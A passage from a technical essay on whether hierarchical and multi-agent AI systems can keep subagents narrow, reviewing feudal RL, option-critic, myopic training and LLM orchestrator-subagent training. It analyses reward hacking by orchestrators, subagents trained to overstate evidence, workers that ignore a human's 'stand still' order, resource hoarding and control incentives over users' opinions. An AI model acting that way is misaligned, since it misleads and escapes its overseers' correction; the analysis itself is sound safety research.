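The manager normally uses a "dilated" memory with ten parts and updates one part per step, so each part retains information for longer. When tests replaced this with an ordinary memory, the system failed completely. Cutting the manager's horizon from ten steps to one also reduced scores, but by less than the other changes did. A flat agent with the dilated memory generally did worse than both the full system and the ordinary flat agent, so the memory alone doesn't explain the gains. Higher values of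 the reward weight α went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value was sometimes below 1.

The separation between levels also made the system easier to adapt. Vezhnevets and colleagues took hierarchical and flat agents that repeated each action four times and retrained them to choose a new action at every step. Starting from the old parameters helped the hierarchical agent in every game they tried, but helped the flat agent only in Ms. Pacman.

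Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, write that FeUdal Networks showed no clear benefit over its LSTM baseline, and that giving the worker task reward makes the manager's value questionable. The first criticism seems too strong for Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, where the best hierarchical agent outscored the others by a factor of 7, but it fits the mixed results elsewhere. The second is harder to answer, because a worker that receives the task reward can learn to play the game without useful goals from the manager.

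Hafner and colleagues' own system, Director, trains its worker on goal reward alone, but the task reward still influences the worker through shared layers. Both levels use the features of a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. The world model's loss includes the error in predicting the task reward, so the task reward shapes the features that the worker sees and the space in which its goal reward measures success. Director does block another path, because the component that compresses goals for the manager sends no gradients into the world model. To keep the task reward from shaping the worker's features, a designer would also have to remove reward prediction from the shared model's loss or give the worker a separate model.

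### Options trained on the whole return

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, do without subgoals. Their workers are options, and a policy over options decides which one runs. The designer specifies only how many options there should be. Training adjusts the policy inside each option with the gradient

Σ_{s,ω} μ(s, ω) · Σ_a [∂π_ω(a | s)/∂θ] · Q_U(s, ω, a)

Here ω is an option, π_ω is its policy, and μ weights each pair of state and option by how often and how early it occurs. The factor Q_U determines which actions the update favours:

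Q_U(s, ω, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · [(1 − β(s′)) · Q_Ω(s′, ω) + β(s′) · V_Ω(s′)]

In each possible next state s′, the option stops with probability β. The expected return is Q_Ω if the option continues and V_Ω if it stops, where V_Ω includes all the reward earned under the options chosen afterwards.

V_Ω plays the same role as the Q_e of Marthi and colleagues. In the two-exit room, the gradient would therefore train the option to take the far exit. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with subgoal methods, in which an option optimises its own reward and ignores how a change would affect the overall objective. An option-critic worker has the protection of neither premise 2 nor premise 3, because its training signal is the task reward and the sum of rewards continues after the option ends.

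The theorem does not require this choice of reward. Bacon and colleagues point out that designers can instead take the gradients with respect to pseudo-rewards. The option would be narrow if Q_U included only pseudo-rewards, and only those up to the end of the subtask.

A second gradient trains the stopping rule. It makes an option less likely to stop where continuing is worth more than the average alternative, and more likely where continuing is worth less. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies both gradients to language models that use only some of their sub-networks, called experts, at a time. In such a design, the task objective determines both what each worker does and how long it runs. Without extra penalties, options trained end to end tend to degenerate, so that one option solves the whole task or control switches at every step.

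Bacon and colleagues tested their method in a grid of four rooms and moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. The agent with options recovered faster than two flat agents. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had specified that doorways were useful. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for moving up and the other for moving down.

An observer could thus understand some options, but only by watching what they did after training. The options had no purpose stated in advance, so there was no instruction to check their behaviour against. In the Atari experiments, all the options, their stopping rules and the policy over them also took their input from one shared layer of 512 units.

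### Gradients from later predictions

Gradients can lengthen a component's horizon even if its own loss covers a single step. Language models are a good place to test this. A model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss at each position scores only the next token. But the model also computes internal vectors, called hidden states, at each position, and later positions read them, so a gradient from a later prediction can flow back and adjust the earlier computation.

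Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two influences. If θ_i stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the full gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i train each position to make its own prediction. The terms with j > i train it to help later predictions, possibly at the expense of its own, which is called pre-caching. Under the alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the present token happens to help later ones too. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two by training some models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training. The loss at each position already covers only the next token, so myopic training shortens the horizon by cutting gradients, without changing the loss.

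They first built a task that rewards preparation. At random positions, a small transformer had to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the ten previous inputs. This was much easier if the model had calculated each sine when the input arrived, though the value had no immediate use. Ordinary training produced this behaviour even when the model needed the sum at only 1% of positions. In that case, the normalised loss was 0.096 with ordinary training and 1.10 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

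The effect was much smaller in natural language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. Wu and colleagues also trained a model that read its past hidden states from the ordinary model and optimised only the present prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss by only 0.02. Most of what GPT-2 passes forward therefore appears to be breadcrumbs, meaning features computed for the present prediction that also help with later ones.

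The gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, which Wu and colleagues tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary pre-training, so part of their gap could come from disrupting what they had already learned. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute at one position would serve the immediate prediction.

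Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify a way that a model can learn to compute features before they are useful, even under myopic training. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if training teaches it to compute a feature that helps at position 40, it will also compute that feature at position 10, where it may be useless. They call this circuit sharing. To remove it, they gave early and late positions separate parameters. In two toy tasks, models with both separate parameters and blocked gradients had the weakest representations of features that were not yet useful.

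They also examined a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and the immediate prediction gave the model no detectable training signal to represent them. The model still represented them, though less accurately than the other squares. Most of the signal for doing so came from circuit sharing, and a smaller part came from pre-caching.

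If an orchestrator and its subagents are language models that run on the same parameters, training the orchestrator also changes the subagents, even with a stop-gradient on the messages between them. They can share circuits, so a habit that training reinforces in the orchestrator, such as reserving resources for later, could appear in a subagent that was never rewarded for it. Separate parameters would prevent this transfer.

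On a collection of simple children's stories, Rofin and colleagues measured a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found, even though Rofin and colleagues used tiny models, so the gap does not depend on model size alone. The two studies also used different data and blocked different gradients. Wu and colleagues let later losses adjust the parameters that convert old hidden states into a readable form, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that path too. The myopic models in the Rofin study still learned simple syntax about as well as ordinary ones.

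A training signal that favours preparation does not guarantee that a model plans. In Gemma 2, a Google model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions contributed less than others to predicting upcoming tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter test, counting a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the text before it. In their simplest case, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

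Of the Qwen-3 models whose internals were examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Deleting the internal features for words like "accountant" made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features fixed many errors, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for planning over a longer range was weaker. The larger models completed more than half of their rhyming couplets correctly, but did not build the line towards a rhyme they had chosen in advance. Earlier work had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that information about upcoming text becomes readable at the line break as models grow, but that its strength varies a lot between model families. All the Qwen models in these experiments are small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so the results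 probably understate how much the strongest models plan.

### Two-speed robot controllers

In current robots, engineers connect or disconnect the levels mainly for performance. In Figure's *Helix*, a controller for humanoid robots, the slow level is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It sends a latent vector to the fast level, an 80-million-parameter network that sets the positions of the upper body 200 times a second. One loss trains both levels, and Figure states that gradients flow from the fast network into the slow one through this vector. The vector is therefore a code like the one in the φ and θ example, and no goal reward fixes its meaning.

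Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, blocks the corresponding gradient with a method it calls knowledge insulation. Its vision-language model, the slow level, learns to predict robot actions as discrete tokens, while a separate "action expert", the fast level, learns to produce continuous movements. A stop-gradient keeps the action expert's errors out of the vision-language model, because the action expert starts untrained and its early gradients would disrupt what the larger model has already learned. The block doesn't make the action expert narrow, because the expert still learns from complete demonstrations of the task.

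These systems learn largely by imitation, so they are limited evidence for the safety argument. Helix learned from about 500 hours of behaviour by human operators, with a loss that measures how far its movements differ from theirs. It has no return to maximise, so it gets no credit for finding a clever way to finish the task sooner. But imitation can produce far-sighted behaviour without any far-sighted reward. If operators routinely move a cup aside because it will be in the way a minute later, the fast network will learn to move the cup. The connected gradients show that joint training of two levels is practical on real robots, but not whether a worker trained this way on task reward would begin to gather resources or resist interruption.

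The newer Helix 02 contains a much closer match to a narrow worker. *Introducing Helix 02* describes an additional bottom level, a network with 10 million parameters that issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation to reproduce human movements while keeping its balance, using more than 1,000 hours of motion data. Its inputs describe the robot's joints and the motion of its base, and it follows joint targets set by the level above. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions, so a bottom level that never trained on dishes can support a fairly long task. Figure achieved this by giving the bottom level a very small job, while the level above still receives the camera images, controls the hands and learns from the task.

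Other designs reuse an existing low-level policy. *OpenHelix* (2025), a survey of two-speed robot models, describes a system called LCB in which a language model produces a latent goal for a pre-trained movement policy. Later end-to-end training can still change such a policy, so pre-training alone doesn't keep it narrow. Freezing the policy's parameters prevents task gradients from altering it.

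But gradients can still pass through a frozen worker to the manager. If θ stays at 1 in the small example, the manager's derivative is still −4, and training raises φ until the manager sends a subgoal of 6. The pair then minimizes the task loss, even though the worker hasn't changed. In a real system, this training may lead the manager to send subgoals unlike any the worker received in its own training, and tests on ordinary subgoals would not show how the worker responds to these unfamiliar ones.

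## Giving workers a share of the task reward

A designer can block every gradient between manager and worker but still expose the worker to the task reward by adding it to the worker's own reward. FeUdal Networks works this way, and it scored higher with both rewards than with the goal reward alone. Designers usually share the task reward deliberately, because a worker that receives it can compensate for the manager's mistakes and fill in details the manager left out. The weights on the two rewards determine how the worker trades off obeying the manager against helping with the task.

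### When a worker disobeys

Let T be the task return that a worker can expect and G the goal return. A worker trained on the mixture maximises

J = T + α · G

Suppose the manager sends the parcel robot to the wrong staircase. If the worker obeys, it earns a goal return of 1.0 and a task return of 0. If it heads for the right staircase instead, it earns a goal return of only 0.2, but a task return of 0.5. At α = 0.5, obeying is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and disobeying is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so training reinforces disobedience. In general, disobeying pays when

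T(disobey) − T(obey) > α · [G(obey) − G(disobey)]

The worker disobeys when the extra task return exceeds α times the goal return it loses. Here it gains 0.5 in task return and loses 0.8 in goal return, so it disobeys at any α below 0.625.

Some designers put the smaller weight on the task instead. Only the ratio matters, so a goal weight of 1.0 and a task weight of 0.5 are equivalent to α = 2. Obeying is then worth 1.0 and disobeying is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot obeys and walks to the wrong staircase.

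Raising α makes disobedience rarer, but no fixed value prevents it in every task. Goal return usually has a ceiling, since a worker can do no better than reach its subgoal, but task return, such as a game score or a sales figure, may have none. At α = 2, a worker gains by abandoning a subgoal worth 1.0 if that brings more than 2.0 in extra task return. It also gains by giving up 0.01 of goal return for more than 0.02 of extra task return, so a mostly obedient worker may still deviate slightly from every subgoal.

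The weight has no effect where an order leaves the worker a choice. Suppose the goal reward is 1.0 for leaving the room, however much fuel the robot has left. Filling the tank first does not reduce the goal return, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and any gain in task return is enough. A worker can therefore carry out every order in full and still gather resources for the rest of the task. This requires T to include rewards from after the subtask; otherwise, the worker optimizes task reward only over its own few steps.

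The inequality is the same whatever the reason for the conflict, though disobedience looks attractive in the staircase example because the manager is wrong. Suppose a person notices a hazard and replaces the robot's subgoal with "stand still". If standing still brings the returns given above for obeying, and walking on brings those for disobeying, a worker trained at α = 0.5 walks on, while one trained on goal reward alone stops, provided its training included such orders.

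### A worker that never receives task reward

Director, the system that Hafner and colleagues built around a shared world model, is the main test of pure reward hiding with modern neural networks. Every 8 steps its manager picks a compact code, and a decoder turns the code into a goal, a vector of 1,024 numbers that describes a state of the world model. The worker earns reward for making the next state s resemble the goal g:

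r = (g · s) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

If the goal is (3, 4), which has length 5, reaching it exactly earns 25/25 = 1. The state (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so it earns only 50/100 = 0.5. The worker trains on sequences that the world model generates, and the network that estimates its future reward predicts only goal reward. The manager maximises task reward plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

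Hafner and colleagues tested this design on tasks where rewards are rare. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot must find a fixed location using a first-person camera and readings from its joints. The controller sets joint torques 50 times a second for up to 3,000 steps, and earns reward only while the robot touches the goal object. DreamerV2, the flat agent that Director builds on, learned only the smallest of the four mazes. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, made some early progress there but often flipped the robot. Director learned to reach the goal reliably in all four.

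The pin-pad tasks remove the difficulty of walking. The agent moves a square around a room and has to step on coloured pads in the right order. It earns 10 points only for completing the sequence. DreamerV2 sometimes found the order with three pads but failed with more. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four pads, struggled with five and failed with six. Director learned every version from three pads to six.

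A worker can support a long and difficult task without ever receiving task reward. It is less clear whether reward hiding itself improved the results, because Director couldn't learn the ant maze without the manager's bonus for unfamiliar states. Giving the worker that bonus too made the robot's leg movements too chaotic and hurt performance, so in that respect the worker did better with a narrower reward.

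Hafner and colleagues also compared two versions of Director on standard benchmarks that need little long-term reasoning, including 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. The worker learned only from goal returns in one version, and from goal returns weighted 1.0 plus task returns weighted 0.5 in the other. The goal-only version learned a wide range of tasks but scored below DreamerV2. Adding task reward closed the gap, and on Atari it raised the median score relative to human players above DreamerV2's.

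Task reward probably helps the worker because a manager that sets one goal every 8 steps can't specify every detail, and the worker can use the reward to fill in the rest. Hafner and colleagues note that task reward mattered less than they had expected. Director managed the long tasks without giving its worker task reward, which is fairly good news for the safety argument because the usual alternative on such tasks is a single far-sighted agent.

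When Director uses several kinds of reward, it divides each kind of return by a running estimate of its standard deviation before combining them, so the effective weights in this experiment can differ from the nominal ones. Suppose that goal returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, and that task returns, which are usually zero, have one of 0.1. In the staircase example, obeying is then worth 1.0/0.4 = 2.5, and disobeying is worth 0.2/0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.1 = 3.0. The worker therefore disobeys, even though the nominal weights favour the goal by two to one.

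Even the goal-only worker has access to information about the task reward, because the shared world model learns to predict that reward. Training on goal reward encourages the worker to act on this information only when doing so helps it reach its goal, which is sometimes the case in Director.

Hafner and colleagues could see this because the world model can turn goals back into images. In Pong, the manager set a higher number on the score display as the goal, and the worker reached it by outplaying its opponent. The goal reward there is practically the same as the task reward, much as it is for Dayan and Hinton's worker when its order is to search for the goal. In the survival game Crafter, the manager set goals with more wood and stone in the inventory, so the worker gathered them. Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often set goals this close to the task itself when the task was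 easy for the worker to learn. Reward hiding therefore keeps a worker only as narrow as its subgoals, and Director's manager has no incentive to keep those narrow. The decoded images at least let an overseer notice when a subgoal has become the whole task.

### Manager-set and shared rewards in teams

Director has one worker. Ahilan and Dayan (2019) extended the feudal idea to teams in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* and found that when several workers act at once, sharing the task reward also makes it harder for each of them to learn.

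In Ahilan and Dayan's first task, a "speaker" that cannot move sees which of several coloured landmarks each "listener" should go to. The listeners can move but don't know their targets. In the usual version of the task, all the agents receive the same reward, based on how far the listeners are from their correct targets. Ahilan and Dayan made the speaker a manager and gave this reward only to the manager. Each listener became a worker, with a reward based on its distance from the landmark the manager had named, even if that landmark was the wrong one.

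They compared this system with two that share the reward. In DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations. In MADDPG, the value estimates used in training are based on every agent's observations and actions. The table gives the mean reward per episode after 100,000 training episodes. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Manager-set reward | Shared reward (MADDPG) | Shared reward (DDPG) |
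|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

With one listener and a few landmarks, MADDPG did as well as the feudal system. With ten listeners, it scored slightly worse than the −18.95 of a policy that ignores the speaker and walks to the middle of the landmarks. One cause is that the shared reward is an average over the listeners. If one of ten listeners moves a metre closer to its target, a manager-set reward improves by the full metre, but the shared reward improves by only a tenth of a metre, and the movements of the other nine can easily hide that change.

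The other advantage is that workers become predictable. They can learn what each message means while the manager is still choosing targets badly, because they earn full reward for going to the landmark it names, even if that landmark is the wrong one. The manager then learns with workers that reliably follow its instructions. In the version with one listener and 12 landmarks, the manager eventually named the correct target every time.

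The systems differ in more than their rewards, though. Ahilan and Dayan specified in advance which landmark each of the feudal system's messages stood for, whereas agents with a shared reward had to develop their own code. The feudal manager also repeated each message for 8 steps, and without this repetition the feudal system did only about as well as MADDPG. Repetition alone doesn't explain the gap, because it did not help MADDPG. It seems to help only when the message also sets the worker's reward.

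A second task shows how a designer can add to a worker's reward without giving it a share of the task reward. Three large workers had to cover three targets among six landmarks without bumping into each other. The workers, not the manager, received the collision penalties. This team covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents in both shared-reward systems collided over four times as often. Ahilan and Dayan point out that reward hiding was incomplete here, because the workers' reward did not come entirely from the manager. But unlike a share of the task reward, a local penalty for damage gives the worker a reason to be careful on its way to the subgoal and no reason to pursue anything beyond it. It also partly provides the penalty on side effects that Drexler's stronger claim requires.

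### Why Kimi K2.5 freezes its subagents

The same difficulty with credit led the Chinese company Moonshot AI to give its subagents no reward. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a language model that can act as an orchestrator, which splits a job into parts, creates subagents to work on them in parallel, and combines their results. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are copies of fixed earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and training treats their output as an observation, like the contents of a web page.

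The Kimi Team gives two reasons for this design. Training both levels together would be unstable, because each would be learning while the other changed. Credit would also be ambiguous, because the final answer can be correct even if some subagents did poor work, or wrong even if some did good work. If ten subagents shared one pass-or-fail result, training on it would reinforce the careless ones whenever the others made up for them.

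The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because without it the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. This can lead to reward hacking, where the orchestrator creates many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. However, the orchestrator could earn that reward by handing out easy subtasks. The last term measures the quality of the final result. The Kimi Team reduces the weights on the first two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that only the quality of the result counts in the end.

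Training also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the total is 53 steps but the critical count is 31. Splitting the 30-step job into two parallel 15-step jobs lowers the critical count to 16. This gives the orchestrator a reason to divide work evenly, which tends to make each subtask shorter.

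On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 working alone. On WideSearch, which requires gathering many facts at once, it scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7%, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These comparisons with a single agent show that an orchestrator can make good use of subagents that never learn from its task, but they don't measure how much better the swarm would be if the subagents learned too.

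Moonshot AI has kept the design in its later products. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the version released in April 2026, describes up to 300 subagents working at once, with only the orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. The swarm now runs on K3, which *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the current help page, repeats the K2.6 account of training almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of how the company trained K3.

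Freezing differs from reward hiding because a frozen subagent receives no reward, not even the goal reward that makes a feudal worker better at obeying its manager. The subagent follows instructions only as well as it did before it was frozen, so the orchestrator has to learn what to ask of it.

### Rewarding subagents for the answer, the subtask or both

Other developers have accepted the credit problem in order to train both levels. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, present a method called M-GRPO that uses the mixed objective almost exactly. Their subagent, which searches the web for the orchestrator, receives

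0.1 · (valid format) + 0.4 · (final answer correct) + 0.5 · (quality of the subtask)

where another language model judges the quality. The orchestrator and the subagent are separate models on separate servers, so no gradient can pass between them. The task reward gets across anyway, because the orchestrator's server writes it to a shared database and the subagent's server reads it from there.

Hong and colleagues explain that too much weight on the final answer makes the reward signal noisy, because a subagent loses reward for the orchestrator's mistakes. Too much weight on the judged quality leads subagents to optimise for scores that don't help the final result.

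Dividing 0.5 by 0.4 gives α = 1.25, so the subagent increases its reward by giving up some judged quality whenever this raises the chance of a correct final answer by more than 1.25 times the loss in quality. Suppose it finds a plausible answer that it can't confirm. A cautious report scores 0.8 for quality and leads to a correct final answer 30% of the time. A confident report scores 0.6 and leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time, because the guess is often right and the orchestrator accepts it. Leaving out the format term, the cautious report earns 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52 and the confident one earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.54. Training would then teach the subagent to overstate its evidence, whereas training on judged quality alone would teach it to stay cautious.

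Hong and colleagues compared three set-ups on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance, averaging each result over three runs. Training both the orchestrator and the subagent worked better than training the orchestrator with a frozen subagent. During training, both of these set-ups earned more reward than a single agent with all the tools. The trained subagent's reward came partly from the final answer, but the experiment didn't include a subagent trained on subtask quality alone. The improvement over the frozen subagent may therefore have come from training the subagent, regardless of whether it received a share of the task reward.

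In a more recent experiment that better isolates the effect of outcome reward, *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to act as both orchestrator and subagent. They used a form of group-relative training, which runs the same question several times and compares the results. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each failed one gets about −0.6. Under shared credit, every subagent gets the advantage of its own attempt, so one that submitted a misleading report in the successful attempt gets +1.7, while one that found the crucial fact in a failed attempt gets −0.6.

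Their method, LEAD-RL, adds a judge that labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. If a helpful report has a negative advantage, or a harmful report has a positive one, the method sets that advantage to 0. All other advantages stay the same. In the example, both the misleading subagent and the one that found the crucial fact therefore get 0. The judge sees the correct answer and the subagent's instructions, report and evidence, but not the orchestrator's final answer.

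All the versions in this BrowseComp comparison started from the same model, which had already learned from worked examples by supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only, subagents frozen | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both, shared outcome credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
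| Both, LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Shared outcome credit made the subagents' reports worse. The proportion of helpful reports fell by 6 points, and the proportion of harmful ones rose slightly. The judge's rules define a harmful report as one that makes a confident claim that misdirects the investigation, for example by presenting weak evidence as established fact. The cautious-report example would lead us to expect this kind of overstatement, although poor credit assignment could produce it without that trade-off. LEAD-RL's figures for report quality are less informative because it trained on the judge's labels. The shared-credit version never received those labels, so its decline doesn't have this problem.

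The accuracy figures differ by only 1 to 3 points. Supervised examples made far more difference than any of the reward schemes. Before this training, the same model scored 58.0% with subagents. The examples added 14.5 points, and LEAD-RL added 1 more. A developer who wanted to keep the task reward away from subagents could have stopped at the examples and lost little accuracy. The system would have been less efficient, though, because LEAD-RL reduced the number of critical steps by about 40%.

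LEAD-RL does not restore reward hiding. Its judge scores whether a report helps to answer the overall question, not whether the subagent followed its instructions. If a subagent is told to check one candidate but instead finds good evidence for another that turns out to be correct, its report counts as helpful. Both parts of the signal, the team's result and the judge's label, therefore depend on the overall task. In this respect, LEAD-RL's subagents are further from narrow workers than those of M-GRPO, whose judge at least scores how well a subagent carried out its subtask.

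Other work also suggests that a single undivided reward trains teams poorly. *MoRSE* (2026) tests a method that assigns credit by comparing only attempts in which the work took the same route through the team. With this method, the share of steps that passed on a set of software tasks rose from about 21% to 28% over ten rounds of training. Ordinary group-relative training on the pooled attempts became unstable and levelled off sooner. Another approach is to improve only the orchestrator's reward. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewards a supervising model for calling the right subagents as well as for the final outcome. With frozen subagents, this improved both the choice of subagents and the accuracy of the final answers.

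The evidence for giving language-model subagents a share of the task reward is mixed. Training subagents worked better than freezing them in both the M-GRPO and LEAD-RL experiments, but the gain in the LEAD-RL experiment was only 0.6 points when the subagents' reward was the raw outcome. Neither experiment included a subagent trained only on how well it carries out its instructions, which would be the closest counterpart of Director. Both experiments measured accuracy, efficiency and report quality, so they can't show whether subagents with a share of the task reward gather resources or resist correction more often.

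### What freezing leaves in place

Freezing a subagent stops the current round of training from changing it but doesn't remove what it learned earlier. The parcel robot's leg controller stays narrow after freezing if it learned only to reach waypoints. A language model has usually learned much more than that. According to the Kimi Team, K2.5's general training rewards outcomes in reasoning and agentic tasks, where the model may take many steps before receiving a reward. If a subagent's checkpoint comes from after some of this training, it keeps whatever habits it learned from those rewards. An earlier checkpoint may have such habits too, because K2.5's supervised examples include responses from earlier Kimi models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

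In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the subagent was frozen only for the second stage of training. In the first stage, it was trained with reinforcement learning on easier questions. The word "frozen" correctly describes such a subagent's present training, but a designer can infer little from it about how narrow the subagent is. To apply premise 2 to a frozen worker, a designer has to know every reward that shaped it, including those from before anyone planned to use it as a worker.

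The second limit arises when both levels share weights. In the simplest case, a developer starts both the orchestrator and the subagents as copies of a model M₀. Training on the task reward turns the orchestrator into M₁, while the subagents stay frozen at M₀. For the next product or round of training, the developer uses M₁, the better model, in both roles. One round later, then, the subagents carry everything the orchestrator learned from the task reward, even though they received no gradient or shared reward while frozen.

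This is a realistic possibility, since the subagents that K2.5's orchestrator created in tests were themselves based on K2.5. Wu, Liu and colleagues also warn about using one model in both roles, but their concern is performance. If a developer trains a model only as an orchestrator and then also uses it as a subagent, the subagent has a role that its latest training didn't cover, and its orchestrator learned to work with different subagents. Their remedy is to train the shared model in both roles, which solves the mismatch by giving up the separation between orchestrator and subagent. They name MATPO and WideSeek-R1 as earlier systems that also train both roles together.

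Separate models avoid the problem. Hong and colleagues chose them because planning and searching require different skills, which a single model such as MATPO's has to combine. A developer could keep the two models separate over many rounds, but would then miss out on improvements to the main model or have to train a new subagent each time. It is easier to limit what a shared model can do as a subagent. In the clinical system, all the subagents run on the same weights, but each gets its own instructions and can output only the types of evidence relevant to its category. This limit holds regardless of the rewards used to train the weights, but it suits subagents that choose from a list much better than those that write code or browse the web.

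## Short optimisation horizons and the incentive to shape the future

A worker can still prepare for the distant future when the task reward is hidden from it. The subagent in the first section is rewarded only for one server's uptime, but it hoards computing capacity because that reward covers a whole month. The argument relies on Premise 3, which limits the worker's signal to a few steps, to remove this incentive.

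The discount factor γ affects what the agent learns through the return used in the training update. Suppose an action gives a reward of −0.1 now and an extra reward of 5 ten steps later. At γ = 0.99, its return is −0.1 + 0.904 × 5 ≈ 4.4, so training makes the action more common. At γ = 0, its return is −0.1, so training makes it less common. The agent still receives the reward of 5, but the update credits it only to the action the agent takes when the reward arrives.

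Farquhar and colleagues built a training method on this effect, and their experiments are the most direct evidence on premise 3. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy of at least two steps, none of which would be sufficient alone. Such hacks are harder to catch than single-step hacks, in which one undesired action earns a high reward. There are more possible sequences to check, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and the agent can reach situations that no overseer has seen before.

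### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to work out which parts of the future an agent has reason to influence. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows never form a loop. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for something it is trying to maximise, and a structure node for any other variable. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe the variable the arrow comes from before it chooses.

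One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the algorithm to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to polarise the user so that clicks become more predictable.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could raise its utility by controlling that variable. The test compares the agent's utility under its optimal policy with the utility it would get if its decision stayed the same but the variable took the value that a different decision would have given it. If the two can differ, the agent has a control incentive. In a made-up example, an algorithm's best policy for getting clicks is to show a user polarising posts, and the user clicks on 15% of them. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that ordinary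 posts would have produced, the rate would be 10%. The difference of 5 percentage points comes entirely through the user's opinions, so the algorithm has a control incentive over them.

With a single decision, a control incentive over a variable is possible if and only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to a utility node, as in posts → opinions → clicks. Whether the incentive actually arises depends on the model's numerical values, but without such a chain, no values can create it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable that has no directed path to its utility.

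A designer can therefore remove an incentive by cutting the chain that creates it. If the algorithm is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original opinions, no chain runs through the user's actual opinions. The algorithm may still change those opinions, but doing so does not increase its reward.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same test to an agent that acts over many steps. In their diagram, action a_i affects state s_i, which affects s_{i+1}, and so on to the last state s_T. Each state also affects the reward for its own step. An ordinary agent's utility includes all of these rewards, so the chain

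a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

exists for every later step j. The agent can have a control incentive over every state and reward from the present to the end.

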